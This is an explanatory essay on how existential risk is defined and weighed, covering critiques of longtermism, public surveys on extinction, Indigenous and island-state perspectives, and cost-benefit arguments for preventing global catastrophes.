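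If a surviving future without the world government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Minimising existential risk would still mean accepting it, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe. Under Ord's sequence, the diversity would be gone before people could consider, in the Long Reflection, whether it mattered.

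*Beyond Existential Risk* shares the longtermist view that the far future matters enormously, but argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That rule makes sense if almost every possible future is either superb or nearly worthless, but much less sense if there are many grades in between. The paper proposes the broader aim of preventing bad "lock-in" (a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave) and improving any lock-in that does happen. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The broader aim deals with the world-government case, but it makes the field rely more heavily on contested values, because people in the field would have to judge which institutions and moral outlooks are somewhat better than others, as well as which disasters are drastic.

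### Does anyone need all three beliefs?

A person can oppose extinction without holding any of the three beliefs in the techno-utopian approach. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because billions of possible people would never be born. Others value the survival of humanity for its own sake, without wanting as many people as possible. Under a few outlooks, painless extinction would not be wrong. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord himself once took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad, because people who never exist cannot suffer.

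It is less clear whether longtermism needs utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp called the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism weak "for now". *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many moral views support it, including ones that limit how good the future can be. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, on Earth and beyond, with little suffering and a flourishing natural world. It holds that, by ordinary moral standards, no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

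A strict total utilitarian who maximises expected value can't say that. If the utopia lasts a billion years and people live for a century, it contains 10¹⁸ lives. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that many is worth 10⁵⁵ lives, so the gamble has the higher expected value. Longtermists who refuse it have dropped at least the unlimited form of one of the three beliefs.

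One reply to Cremer and Kemp in the forum debate was that much milder views justify nearly the same actions. For example, someone might want a population of eight billion unmodified humans to continue living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and give each future person a hundredth of the weight of a person alive today. If each life lasts eighty years, that future contains ten trillion people, who together count for about twelve times as much as the present population. Under these assumptions, the earlier example of a $100 million programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would cost about $12 per year of life instead of $310, well below Coefficient's threshold of $100.

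This is a good reply about extinction, although the imaginary person still believes that it is better for more happy people to exist, which many people doubt. But it doesn't justify the rest of the definition. A world of eight billion contented people who never modify themselves or leave the Earth would resemble Cremer and Kemp's billion-year society, which is a catastrophe under Bostrom's wording if technology has permanently stopped advancing. Someone who wants this future and a transhumanist who dreads it can both support a pandemic treaty, even though they would disagree about almost everything that came afterwards.

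### How rare are these values?

Cremer and Kemp's direct evidence that few people hold the techno-utopian approach is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarianism is only one form of consequentialism, so the survey does show that it has no majority among philosophers. But Cremer and Kemp also say that philosophers have no consensus on moral theory, so any other theory would struggle to win a majority. And philosophers are not representative of people in general.

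Cremer and Kemp's other piece of evidence is the 2007 survey of transhumanists. It covered only people who had joined an association, so it can't show how many others share their ideas. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the public would accept some or all of transhumanism's premises. Their conclusion is probably still right, because a combination of three beliefs can't be more common than the rarest of them, and at least one of these is unusual. Studies of how ordinary people judge extinction give a better idea of where the public and the field differ.

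### What people think about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked them in the expected order, from no catastrophe as best to extinction as worst, then judged which step was greater. Someone who cares mainly about the victims will choose the step from no deaths to 80%, because it kills more people, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future will choose the step from 80% to 100%, because only that step ends it. Parfit chose the second step, as do many researchers in the field. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose it as judging extinction "uniquely bad".

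They also varied the story. In some versions the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In another, the researchers reminded participants that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the last, they told participants that survivors would reach a future without war, crime or depression, better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The final column is for people who named existential risk as their most important cause, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups.

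| Version of the story | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The top row is the best evidence for Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field's outlook is unusual. Only about a fifth of the public shares a judgement that 86% of the field's supporters make without prompting. The supporters' figure comes from 28 people, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

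In the bottom row, however, most members of the public agree with the supporters once they are told that the future will be magnificent, so part of the disagreement seems to be about facts. In a separate American sample, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might adopt the field's view if they thought harder, and report that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That may be so, but participants who read the utopian story were simply told that everything would turn out well. People might doubt this even after careful thought, and whether to believe it is part of the dispute.

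Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). About two-thirds of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese said that extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the experts' 6% in the forecasting tournament. The median Chinese respondent put it at 15%.

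Participants' answers about priorities depended on the question. When the researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When they asked another American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The rankings for extinction varied more than they would have if people had answered at random, so many participants must have put it near the top of the list and many others near the bottom.

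Coleman and colleagues then tried to teach people the field's way of reasoning. In one experiment, participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, and most answered the practice questions correctly. Afterwards, they rated extinction against healthcare, education and other issues no differently from an untrained group. The training did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, to 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. Perhaps people base their priorities on something other than expected value, such as a stronger duty to those who are suffering now. The training may also have been too short to change their minds.

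Opinion on AI shows a similar gap between believing in a danger and putting it first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The title is unfair to the respondents, because a voter who puts the cost of living and healthcare first may still care a good deal about extinction, and may doubt that a vote can do much about it.

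This evidence does not represent humanity as a whole. The samples in both psychological studies came largely from online panels, and the Chinese sample had 143 people after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. Neither study included a national sample from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. ORI plans nationally representative surveys for *The End of the World*, a project that began in 2025, and calls the existing literature "scanty".

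### Does it matter that a view is unpopular?

An unpopular view can be true. The first people to call for the abolition of slavery were a small minority, and they were right. Cremer and Kemp accept this and argue instead from uncertainty. Since nobody knows which moral theory is correct, they think it reckless to let a single unusual one guide decisions that affect everyone. This is a good reason for a field to hear from people with other outlooks, but not a reason to think that the majority is right.

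In several replies, participants in the forum debate defended specialisation. They argued that every field attracts people who care unusually strongly about its subject, as animal welfare groups attract vegetarians, and that few people in a random sample of humanity would want to spend their careers on extinction. If people with each moral outlook have the most influence over the part of the world they care about most, every group may do better by its own standards than if each field mirrored the general population.

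The argument works well for research, since a philosopher who writes about the far future imposes nothing on people who find the topic pointless. It is weaker for policy, because existential risk researchers advise governments, and a measure such as universal surveillance to stop bioterrorism would affect people who never accepted the reasoning behind it. Defenders answer that democratic lawmaking brings in many other interests before anything becomes law. This offers some protection, but only if the advisers make their values plain enough for ministers to notice them.

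Specialisation also doesn't justify pressure on dissenters. Cremer and Kemp report that some senior scholars tried to stop their paper from appearing, largely for fear of offending funders. They said they did not know whether the fears were justified, and several funders replied publicly that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. But if fear keeps researchers silent, even without good reason, the field looks more united than it is.

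Another defence against the charge of being undemocratic is that future people can't vote, so ordinary politics favours the living, and a field full of longtermists helps to correct that bias. Future generations certainly have interests in a stable climate and the safe storage of nuclear waste, but the argument is less convincing when the question is whether those generations should exist at all, or whether they should be posthuman. People who may never be born have no known wishes on these questions, so those who claim to represent them end up relying on their own wishes. A person would already have to accept much of longtermism to see the field as representing future people.

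The forum post *Technocracy vs populism* treats the dispute as one over how much to leave to experts, and argues that populist decision-making leads on average to worse results. This is partly right for technical decisions, since a vote can't establish whether a virus could escape from a laboratory. But calling a result "worse" assumes a goal, and Cremer and Kemp's complaint is about who chooses the goal. Virologists' expertise gives them no extra authority on goals such as whether humanity ought to settle the galaxy.

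### Separating extinction from the ethics of the future

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to divide the field's work into four inquiries, which the standard definitions run together:

- **Extinction ethics** asks how bad human extinction would be, and why.
- **Existential ethics** asks which kinds of society are good or bad, now and in the far future.
- **The study of catastrophic risks** estimates what could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is.
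- **The study of extinction risks** estimates what could kill everybody, including catastrophes that might lead to it.

The first two are mostly philosophical and the last two mostly scientific, so a volcanologist could estimate the odds of a huge eruption without taking a position on posthumanity.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and the chance of permanent technological stagnation at 4%, but announces only a combined existential risk of 5%. A reader who doesn't mind stagnation needs the 1%, but can't recover it from the total. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly present Ord's estimate of one in six as the chance of extinction, although it also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Separate figures would have prevented this mistake with little extra work.

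Some researchers already work this way. *Extinction of the human species*, the 2025 review, notes that the wider category includes "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios" and covers only scenarios that relate to extinction. But the separation can't be complete. A researcher with funds for one project has to choose between studying a disease that might kill everyone and a tyranny that might last forever, and scientific evidence alone can't settle that choice. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always involve some values, and that people will have to debate them before deciding whether a countermeasure is proportionate. Their proposal would let other people see those values and substitute their own.

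### Which parts hold up

Extinction is the part of the definition with the widest support. Most people in both countries consider it bad, and so do utilitarians, their critics, and Cremer and Kemp. They agree that it is very bad, but not that it is far worse than the death of 80% of humanity. The claim that preventing extinction should outrank every other aim depends on that further judgement, which only a minority of the public makes unprompted.

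People with different values would probably also agree that permanent collapse and permanent tyranny are existential catastrophes, provided that the description includes the misery. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest that the field begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. A world of mass slavery would be on any such list. Agreement weakens as the imagined society becomes more tolerable, and people would disagree sharply about a mild, popular and permanent world government.

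The idea of "lost potential" has more public support than its critics might expect, but in a different sense from Bostrom's. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The first two concern more than the immediate victims. But someone who mourns the loss of music, medicine and everything else people have made values what humanity already has, and need not want humanity to reach technological maturity or create as many happy beings as the universe can hold.

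Stagnation remains the most contested part of the definition. Anyone who calls a just and comfortable society a catastrophe because it has stopped inventing things has to believe that the missing future would have been much better, and that failing to create it is a serious loss even if nobody is worse off. Schubert and colleagues asked an American sample a similar question, whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

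## Whose world has to end for a threat to count as existential?

A reader can reject Bostrom's view of stagnation and still define an existential threat as a threat to humanity as a whole. Several Indigenous and Black writers dispute that definition, arguing that colonisation and slavery have already ended whole worlds and that a definition limited to the species leaves them out.

### Catastrophes that people have lived through

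In the nineteenth century the United States forced some of the Potawatomi, a people of the Great Lakes, to move about a thousand miles south to the Great Plains. In *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte counts the removal as an ecological catastrophe caused by humans, because it gave people very little time to adapt to a different climate and ecosystem.

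An earlier essay, Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), compares this history with popular stories about climate collapse. Non-Indigenous people dread the collapse of ecosystems, economic crashes, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures, all of which Indigenous peoples have already endured under colonialism. When a people loses access to an animal or plant that its culture depends on, the effect on that people is comparable to the species going extinct.

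Whyte also imagines how earlier generations of the Anishinaabe, the wider group that includes the Potawatomi, would see their descendants' lives. They would find some of their nations in Oklahoma and Kansas, and others poorer and less healthy than their neighbours, with little power to protect the land around them. Whyte calls this "dramatically curtailed collective agency". The phrase closely resembles Bostrom's definition of existential risk, in which a catastrophe would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life.

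Bostrom (2002) notes that genocide annihilated several Native American nations, and he lists permanent enslavement beside genocide among the local terminal harms. He calls a harm terminal if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to", so the 2002 standard depends partly on the victims' own aspirations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaces this wording with a permanent and drastic reduction in "quality of life". If a nation's members live longer than their great-grandparents did but can't govern themselves or return to their land, their loss is terminal by the 2002 standard, but it is debatable whether it meets the 2013 one.

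The 2013 paper also puts scope on a single scale, which runs from one person, through a region or distinct group, to all of humanity, then to humanity over many generations, and finally to humanity over nearly all generations. This scale has no obvious place for a harm that is limited to one people but affects every later generation, such as the destruction of that people.

Survival makes classification harder still. Whyte quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse". *How can we reclaim the apocalypse*, from advaya, quotes the human rights advocate Ayisha Siddiqa, who says of oppressed peoples, "We've experienced multiple extinctions, and we're still here." Nobody survives a biological extinction, so both must mean the end of a way of life. Bostrom's grid classes the harm to a people that finds ways of coping as endurable. If a government sent the children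 of two nations to boarding schools, and one nation secretly kept its language alive while the other lost it, the grid would rank the first as less gravely harmed. That ranking is a reasonable measure of outcomes but a poor measure of what the government did, since its policy was the same in both cases.

Some of these losses also involved enormous numbers of deaths. Whyte cites an estimate by Heather Davis and Zoe Todd that colonisation led to the deaths of 50 million Indigenous people in the Americas. The world's population in 1500 was probably under 500 million, so this was about a tenth of humanity, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. The deaths took place over more than a century and in one hemisphere, and disease caused most of them. Even so, the colonisation of the Americas is a better historical example of a global catastrophe than either world war.

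### "Mere ripples"

Critics often quote Bostrom's remark about "mere ripples" without the argument around it. Bostrom was explaining why people handle existential risks badly. People learned to manage wild animals, epidemics and wars by trial and error, because those dangers recurred and left survivors, but nobody can learn that way from an event that ends everything. The quoted sentence also begins by calling these recurring disasters tragic for the people immediately affected.

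His claim that past disasters barely changed the sum of human happiness depends on which population the deaths are compared with. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people. That was about 3% of everyone then alive, about 0.06% of the roughly 117 billion people ever born, and less than a hundred-millionth of the 10¹⁶ lives that the future might hold on a low estimate. Any past event can look minor if the total is large enough. Measured against the population of Poland or Belarus, the same war was one of the greatest disasters on record.

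The claim that they did not settle the fate of the species is harder to defend, partly because Bostrom, a few lines later, names the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created. He counts it because some of the bomb's builders had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. The United States built that bomb to win the Second World War. The war led governments to build the weapons that top most lists of existential risks, so it may well have affected the fate of the species, even if it did not decide it.

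In 2013 Bostrom returned to the point with a graph of world population over the previous century, on which the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". He is right, because births elsewhere soon offset the deaths. But a graph of Europe's Jewish population would show a fall from about 9.5 million in 1933 to 3.5 million in 1950. World population is the wrong measure of the destruction of a people, since it can keep rising while one people after another disappears. Bostrom used the graph to argue that extinction is terrible because it destroys the future, not because it would sharply reduce the population. The same reasoning applies to destroying a people, which takes away that people's future.

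### The neglect of genocide research

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods go further and accuse the field of ignoring scholarship it ought to use. In March 2020 they repeated Bostrom's comparison of the number of papers on dung beetles and human extinction, and added "genocide", the term under which scholars had already been studying the deliberate destruction of human groups. They found 100 papers on "human extinction", 2,103 on "dung beetles" and 7,166 on "genocide".

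The count shows that this research exists, but measuring how much of it existential risk researchers have read would require a count of their citations. Schuster and Woods say they found no evidence that Bostrom or anyone else in the field had studied Indigenous responses to genocide. Genocide research could help the field even with the risks it already studies. A regime that tried to impose a permanent tyranny would need many people to carry out its orders, and historians of genocide have studied in detail how regimes find them.

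Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide threatens the species, because its perpetrators want to permanently remove some ways of being human, and no political system or feature of human nature reliably stops them. This would bring genocide close to Bostrom's own idea of a permanent limit on humanity's potential.

The argument is only partly convincing. A people that has been destroyed can add nothing more to humanity's future, so each genocide permanently narrows that future. But it is hard to call the loss from any single genocide drastic for humanity as a whole, and genocide could happen anywhere without being able to happen everywhere at once. Five centuries of conquest, taken together, are harder to judge, because someone who thinks much of the future's value lies in the variety of human societies could conclude that humanity has already lost a substantial share of its potential.

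### One kind of person standing for everybody

The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter offers an explanation of how a word as inclusive as "humanity" can leave people out. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which applies her work to AI safety and tests it against a large set of conference papers, summarises her 2003 essay. Christian Europe had defined people by their relation to God. Later secular thinkers defined them by their reason and took the white, propertied Western man, whom Wynter calls "Man", as the model. Colonisers and slaveholders used this new standard to classify Black and Indigenous people as less than fully human. Wynter calls the result "overrepresentation", meaning that one kind of person is treated as representing the whole species and his well-being is taken for everyone's.

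Silva and Oduro infer that a definition of safety also determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". On this account, some people's harms can be left out without anyone intending it. A researcher can sincerely want to protect all of humanity while picturing only a particular part of it.

Wynter's argument has little force against the definition of extinction risk, which counts every person equally. The broader definitions are also impartial as written. Under them, a plague that killed everyone in Europe and North America would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, and nor would one that killed everyone in Africa. But partiality can enter when someone judges whether the survivors would rebuild. An analyst who thinks of civilisation mainly as laboratories, chip factories and universities may expect recovery after the African plague but doubt it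 after the European and North American one. That forecast might be right, given where those facilities are, but it would put the African plague in a lesser category than a disaster of similar size.

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) criticize popular and academic writing on human extinction and global catastrophe, asking "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They argue that these writers are concerned with "securing white futures" rather than with futures in general. They contrast this writing with Black, Indigenous and other non-white traditions of imagining the future, which they consider more just.

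One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is a 2008 book chapter by the economist Robin Hanson about shelters for surviving near-extinction. Hanson reasoned that a hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even a farming one. So he suggested it might make sense to stock a refuge with practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would wait there and later begin the return to industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replies in *Bizarre Accusations* that the plan was to hire such people, with their consent and for whatever pay they required, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

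Hanson is right about the passage, which doesn't mention force, but a milder criticism is fair. The plan puts foragers in the refuge so that they and their descendants can eventually rebuild industry, and it doesn't consider whether they would want to. If their descendants chose to remain foragers for good, Bostrom's 2013 scheme would class the result as permanent stagnation, an existential catastrophe, however content they were. That reflects an assumption about which way of life counts as the human future, but it isn't evidence of a racial motive. Mitchell and Chaudhury would need a different kind of evidence to support their claim about what drives these writers.

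### The end of the world from below

People at the bottom of their societies talk about the end of the world, as comfortable people do. *The Apocalypse from Below* (Davidson, 2024), an article in the *American Political Science Review*, collects examples. The preacher Thomas Müntzer promised poor Germans in the sixteenth century that all things would be held in common after the apocalypse. Visions of the end inspired Nat Turner's revolt of enslaved people in 1831. Allan Boesak, a theologian who opposed apartheid in South Africa, thought that readers who had not suffered oppression would find it very hard to understand the Book of Revelation.

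Many of these people hoped for the end. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet", a disaster destroys New York, and a Black man who survives can eat in a hotel that had been closed to him. Davidson defines an apocalypse as a catastrophe that destroys the familiar institutions and practices of the present, and people enslaved by those institutions have little reason to mourn them. Existential risk researchers usually treat the collapse of civilisation as a loss for everyone. Everyone would suffer from losing food and medicine, probably the poor first, but the end of a plantation economy would not be a loss for everyone.

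Davidson accepts that apocalyptic talk is dangerous, because it makes a single course of events look inevitable and closes down debate. Davidson's defence of it borrows from just war theory, which judges a war by its cause, conduct and consequences. In Davidson's view, oppressed people have a just cause for talking this way because ordinary politics offers them very few options, and imagining the end of the existing order opens new ones. Powerful people have many options but hide them by speaking as if catastrophe left only one. European colonisers did this when they presented the violent seizure of Indigenous land as necessary.

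This is a test of political effects and doesn't help decide whether a predicted catastrophe will happen. A warning about an engineered virus is just as true or false from a billionaire as from a farm worker. Applying the test also requires first deciding who is oppressed. Davidson decides this by a group's position in society rather than its own sense of grievance, to exclude far-right movements that claim to be victims.

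Davidson adds that even a prediction of human extinction comes from a particular position and refers to the end of a particular world. That is true of what people grieve for when they imagine extinction, but less true of extinction itself, which would kill people in every society, including those who had never thought of the bomb as their problem.

### Island states and the world court

Governments of low-lying islands have some of the clearest claims to the word "existential." Samoa's ambassador spoke for the 39 members of the Alliance of Small Island States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that the alliance asked for urgent legal measures against the "existential threat" of climate change and rising seas. In September 2025, the alliance and a group of the world's least developed countries issued a joint statement, quoted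 in the Jamaica Gleaner's *AOSIS, LDCs insist on 1.5 degrees goal* (2025). The statement describes islands "facing the risk of disappearance" and says that the survival of nations depends on urgent climate action.

The same governments distinguish between the survival of their land, their peoples and their states, and use the language of survival only where it helps them. Wesley Simina, the president of Micronesia, told island leaders in 2024 that climate change was the single greatest threat to the livelihoods, security and well-being of Pacific peoples. But in *Statement of President Wesley W. Simina on Sea-level rise* (2024), he also insists that, under international law, rising seas do not threaten the continued statehood of any established state. This matters in practice because a state that ceased to exist in law could lose its seat at the United Nations and its rights over a vast area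 of ocean, just when its people most needed both.

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice described climate change as "an existential problem of planetary proportions" that endangers all forms of life, as quoted in JusticeInfo's *The ICJ acts on climate change*. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists moderate global warming as an endurable risk and counts warming as existential only if it becomes a runaway greenhouse effect. The judges and Bostrom may agree about the climate, but they use "existential" for different degrees of danger.

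The opinion was unanimous but not legally binding, according to AFP's *Key points from the ICJ's historic climate decision* (2025). The court found that people harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations, and Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in the Carbon Brief article *ICJ*, note that its reasoning relies largely on existing international law. The UN had asked what follows when states cause "significant harm" to the climate system, a much lower bar than existential harm. An island that loses a fifth of its farmland could therefore have a claim without proving that its existence is in danger. The alliance still cites the court in support of the 1.5°C limit on warming, in AOSIS's September 2026 press release *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C*.

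### "Is that not existential for him?"

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, used the word "existential" even more broadly on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended Britain's summit on AI safety. In a speech at the American embassy in London, which the White House published, she first described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons that could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She called these threats profound and said they demanded global action. Then she described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

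She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and about democracy amid widespread disinformation. She wanted to widen the summit's subject, and proposed that "AI safety" cover the full range of risks, from threats to individuals to threats to humanity as a whole.

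Bostrom's grid already covers harms to some of these people. He classes death, severe brain damage and a lifetime prison sentence as personal terminal harms. The elderly man's loss would be terminal if he died for lack of treatment, and endurable if he won his appeal and got his plan back. Harris and Bostrom could agree on every fact about his case and disagree only about whether to call it "existential".

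### One word at three scales

Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that this broader usage runs together three separate things:

| What is at stake | Example | Place in Bostrom's 2002 grid |
|---|---|---|
| One person's life, or all that makes it worth living | The man without a health plan | Personal; terminal if he dies or never recovers |
| The survival of a people | Conquest, genocide, perhaps the loss of a homeland | Local; terminal if the people can't recover |
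| The survival of the species | A pandemic that kills everyone | Global and terminal |

Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes: an appeals office for patients who lose their health cover, sea walls for an atoll, or an early-warning system for engineered diseases. If all three threats are called "existential", the minister learns only that each is very serious for somebody, and can't use the word to rank them. A narrow definition at least singles out human extinction, which includes the other threats because it would also end every people and every person.

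The critics answer that choosing the scale is a value judgement. Security theorists call the thing under threat the "referent object", and the facts of a disaster don't determine which one to choose. Bostrom concedes part of this in the 2013 paper, writing that the seriousness of a risk "depends on an evaluation". For simplicity, he then assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they are lived or whether the people already exist.

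On those assumptions, a disaster that kills ten thousand people scattered around the world is as bad as one that kills all ten thousand members of a single people, if the lives and their later effects are otherwise alike. Many would say that the second disaster destroys something more, such as a language, a body of law and a relationship with a place. The 1948 Genocide Convention reflects this view by making it a crime to try to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in addition to the crime of murdering its members.

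Defenders of the narrow definition can hold that only individual lives matter, so the end of a people adds no loss beyond the harm to its members. But then they must also give up some popular reasons for fearing extinction, such as the loss of all human progress. Anyone who gives that reason cares about a shared inheritance as well as the number of lives. A people of ten thousand has an inheritance too, and it would be odd to mourn the loss of humanity's but not theirs.

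This answer does not make the three scales equal. Anyone who values the survival of peoples has reason to think human extinction worse than the loss of any one people, because extinction would end them all. But the critics do establish that a harm can be total for the people it strikes and still fall outside the category, so "not existential" can't mean "minor". Speakers could avoid much of the confusion by saying whose existence they mean, as Simina does in separating the islands' peoples from their statehood. The minister would then have three clear claims to compare, but would still have to decide how much a people's survival is worth beyond the lives of its members.

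## Is there good reason to put extinction ahead of harms happening now?

*The case for reducing existential risks*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a simple reason to put extinction first, which is that a civilisation can solve its other problems later only if it survives. This applies to humanity as a whole but not to each person in it, because a child who dies of malaria this year gains nothing from a cure discovered in 2060. To show that extinction deserves priority, people who hold this view have to compare how much is at stake. Some count everyone who might ever live, and others count only people alive today.

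### Counting everyone who might live

The low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives also appears in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century. On that estimate, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth a hundred million lives. The same reduction would save an expected 80 of the eight billion people alive now, so almost all of its value comes from people who do not yet exist.

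Bostrom's larger figure is 10⁵⁴ years of experience for minds running on computers, which makes 10⁵² lives of a century each. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and considers a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. Even that, he writes, is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". His own inputs give a far bigger multiple:

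10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, or 10²¹ times a billion lives

The published multiple is therefore too small by a factor of ten billion. This doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion, which is a reason for caution, because if a factor of ten billion doesn't change the answer, nothing that happens to people alive today could change it either.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved. Someone who accepts that figure and values future lives as much as present ones will struggle to justify spending thousands of dollars to save one person from malaria.

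### Counting only people alive today

Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation. A cut of 0.0125 points, or one chance in 8,000, saves as many lives in expectation as a programme that is certain to save a million. This version of the argument counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on longtermism.

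Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the same idea in a standard government cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, far more than the tenth of humanity that definitions usually require. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

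They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

1. At least five in nine people would die in a global catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
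2. American agencies put a money value on such savings by finding out how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
3. Shulman and Thornley assume that the costs come immediately and the benefits only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.
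4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the package costs.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the size of the risk and how well money reduces it, and gave no weight to future generations. In 65% of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP every year (more than $310 billion, according to Gilson's 2026 interview with Jones). In 33%, it was to spend nothing.

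*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives an even larger figure. In their model, people would give up 70% or more of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The figure is so high partly because survivors in the model enjoy lasting abundance, so they have an unusually good life to lose.

### The same money spent on bed nets

These calculations show that governments in rich countries would serve their own citizens by spending more on preventing catastrophes, but not that this is the best way to save lives. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, the charity evaluator GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or roughly $5,000 a life. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, their package would save five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. They think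 a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000. To match GiveWell's $5,000, the package would have to cut the risk by 1.6 points, nearly all of the 1.85% that they estimate for the decade.

The forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* includes an objection to Jones that makes the same comparison. The $10 million that Jones assigns to an American life is about 2,000 times what it costs to save a life through the best global health charities. The official figure is high because it measures what Americans will pay for their own safety, and people pay more for safety as they get richer. The same method would give a much smaller figure in Malawi, but that wouldn't mean a Malawian's life matters less.

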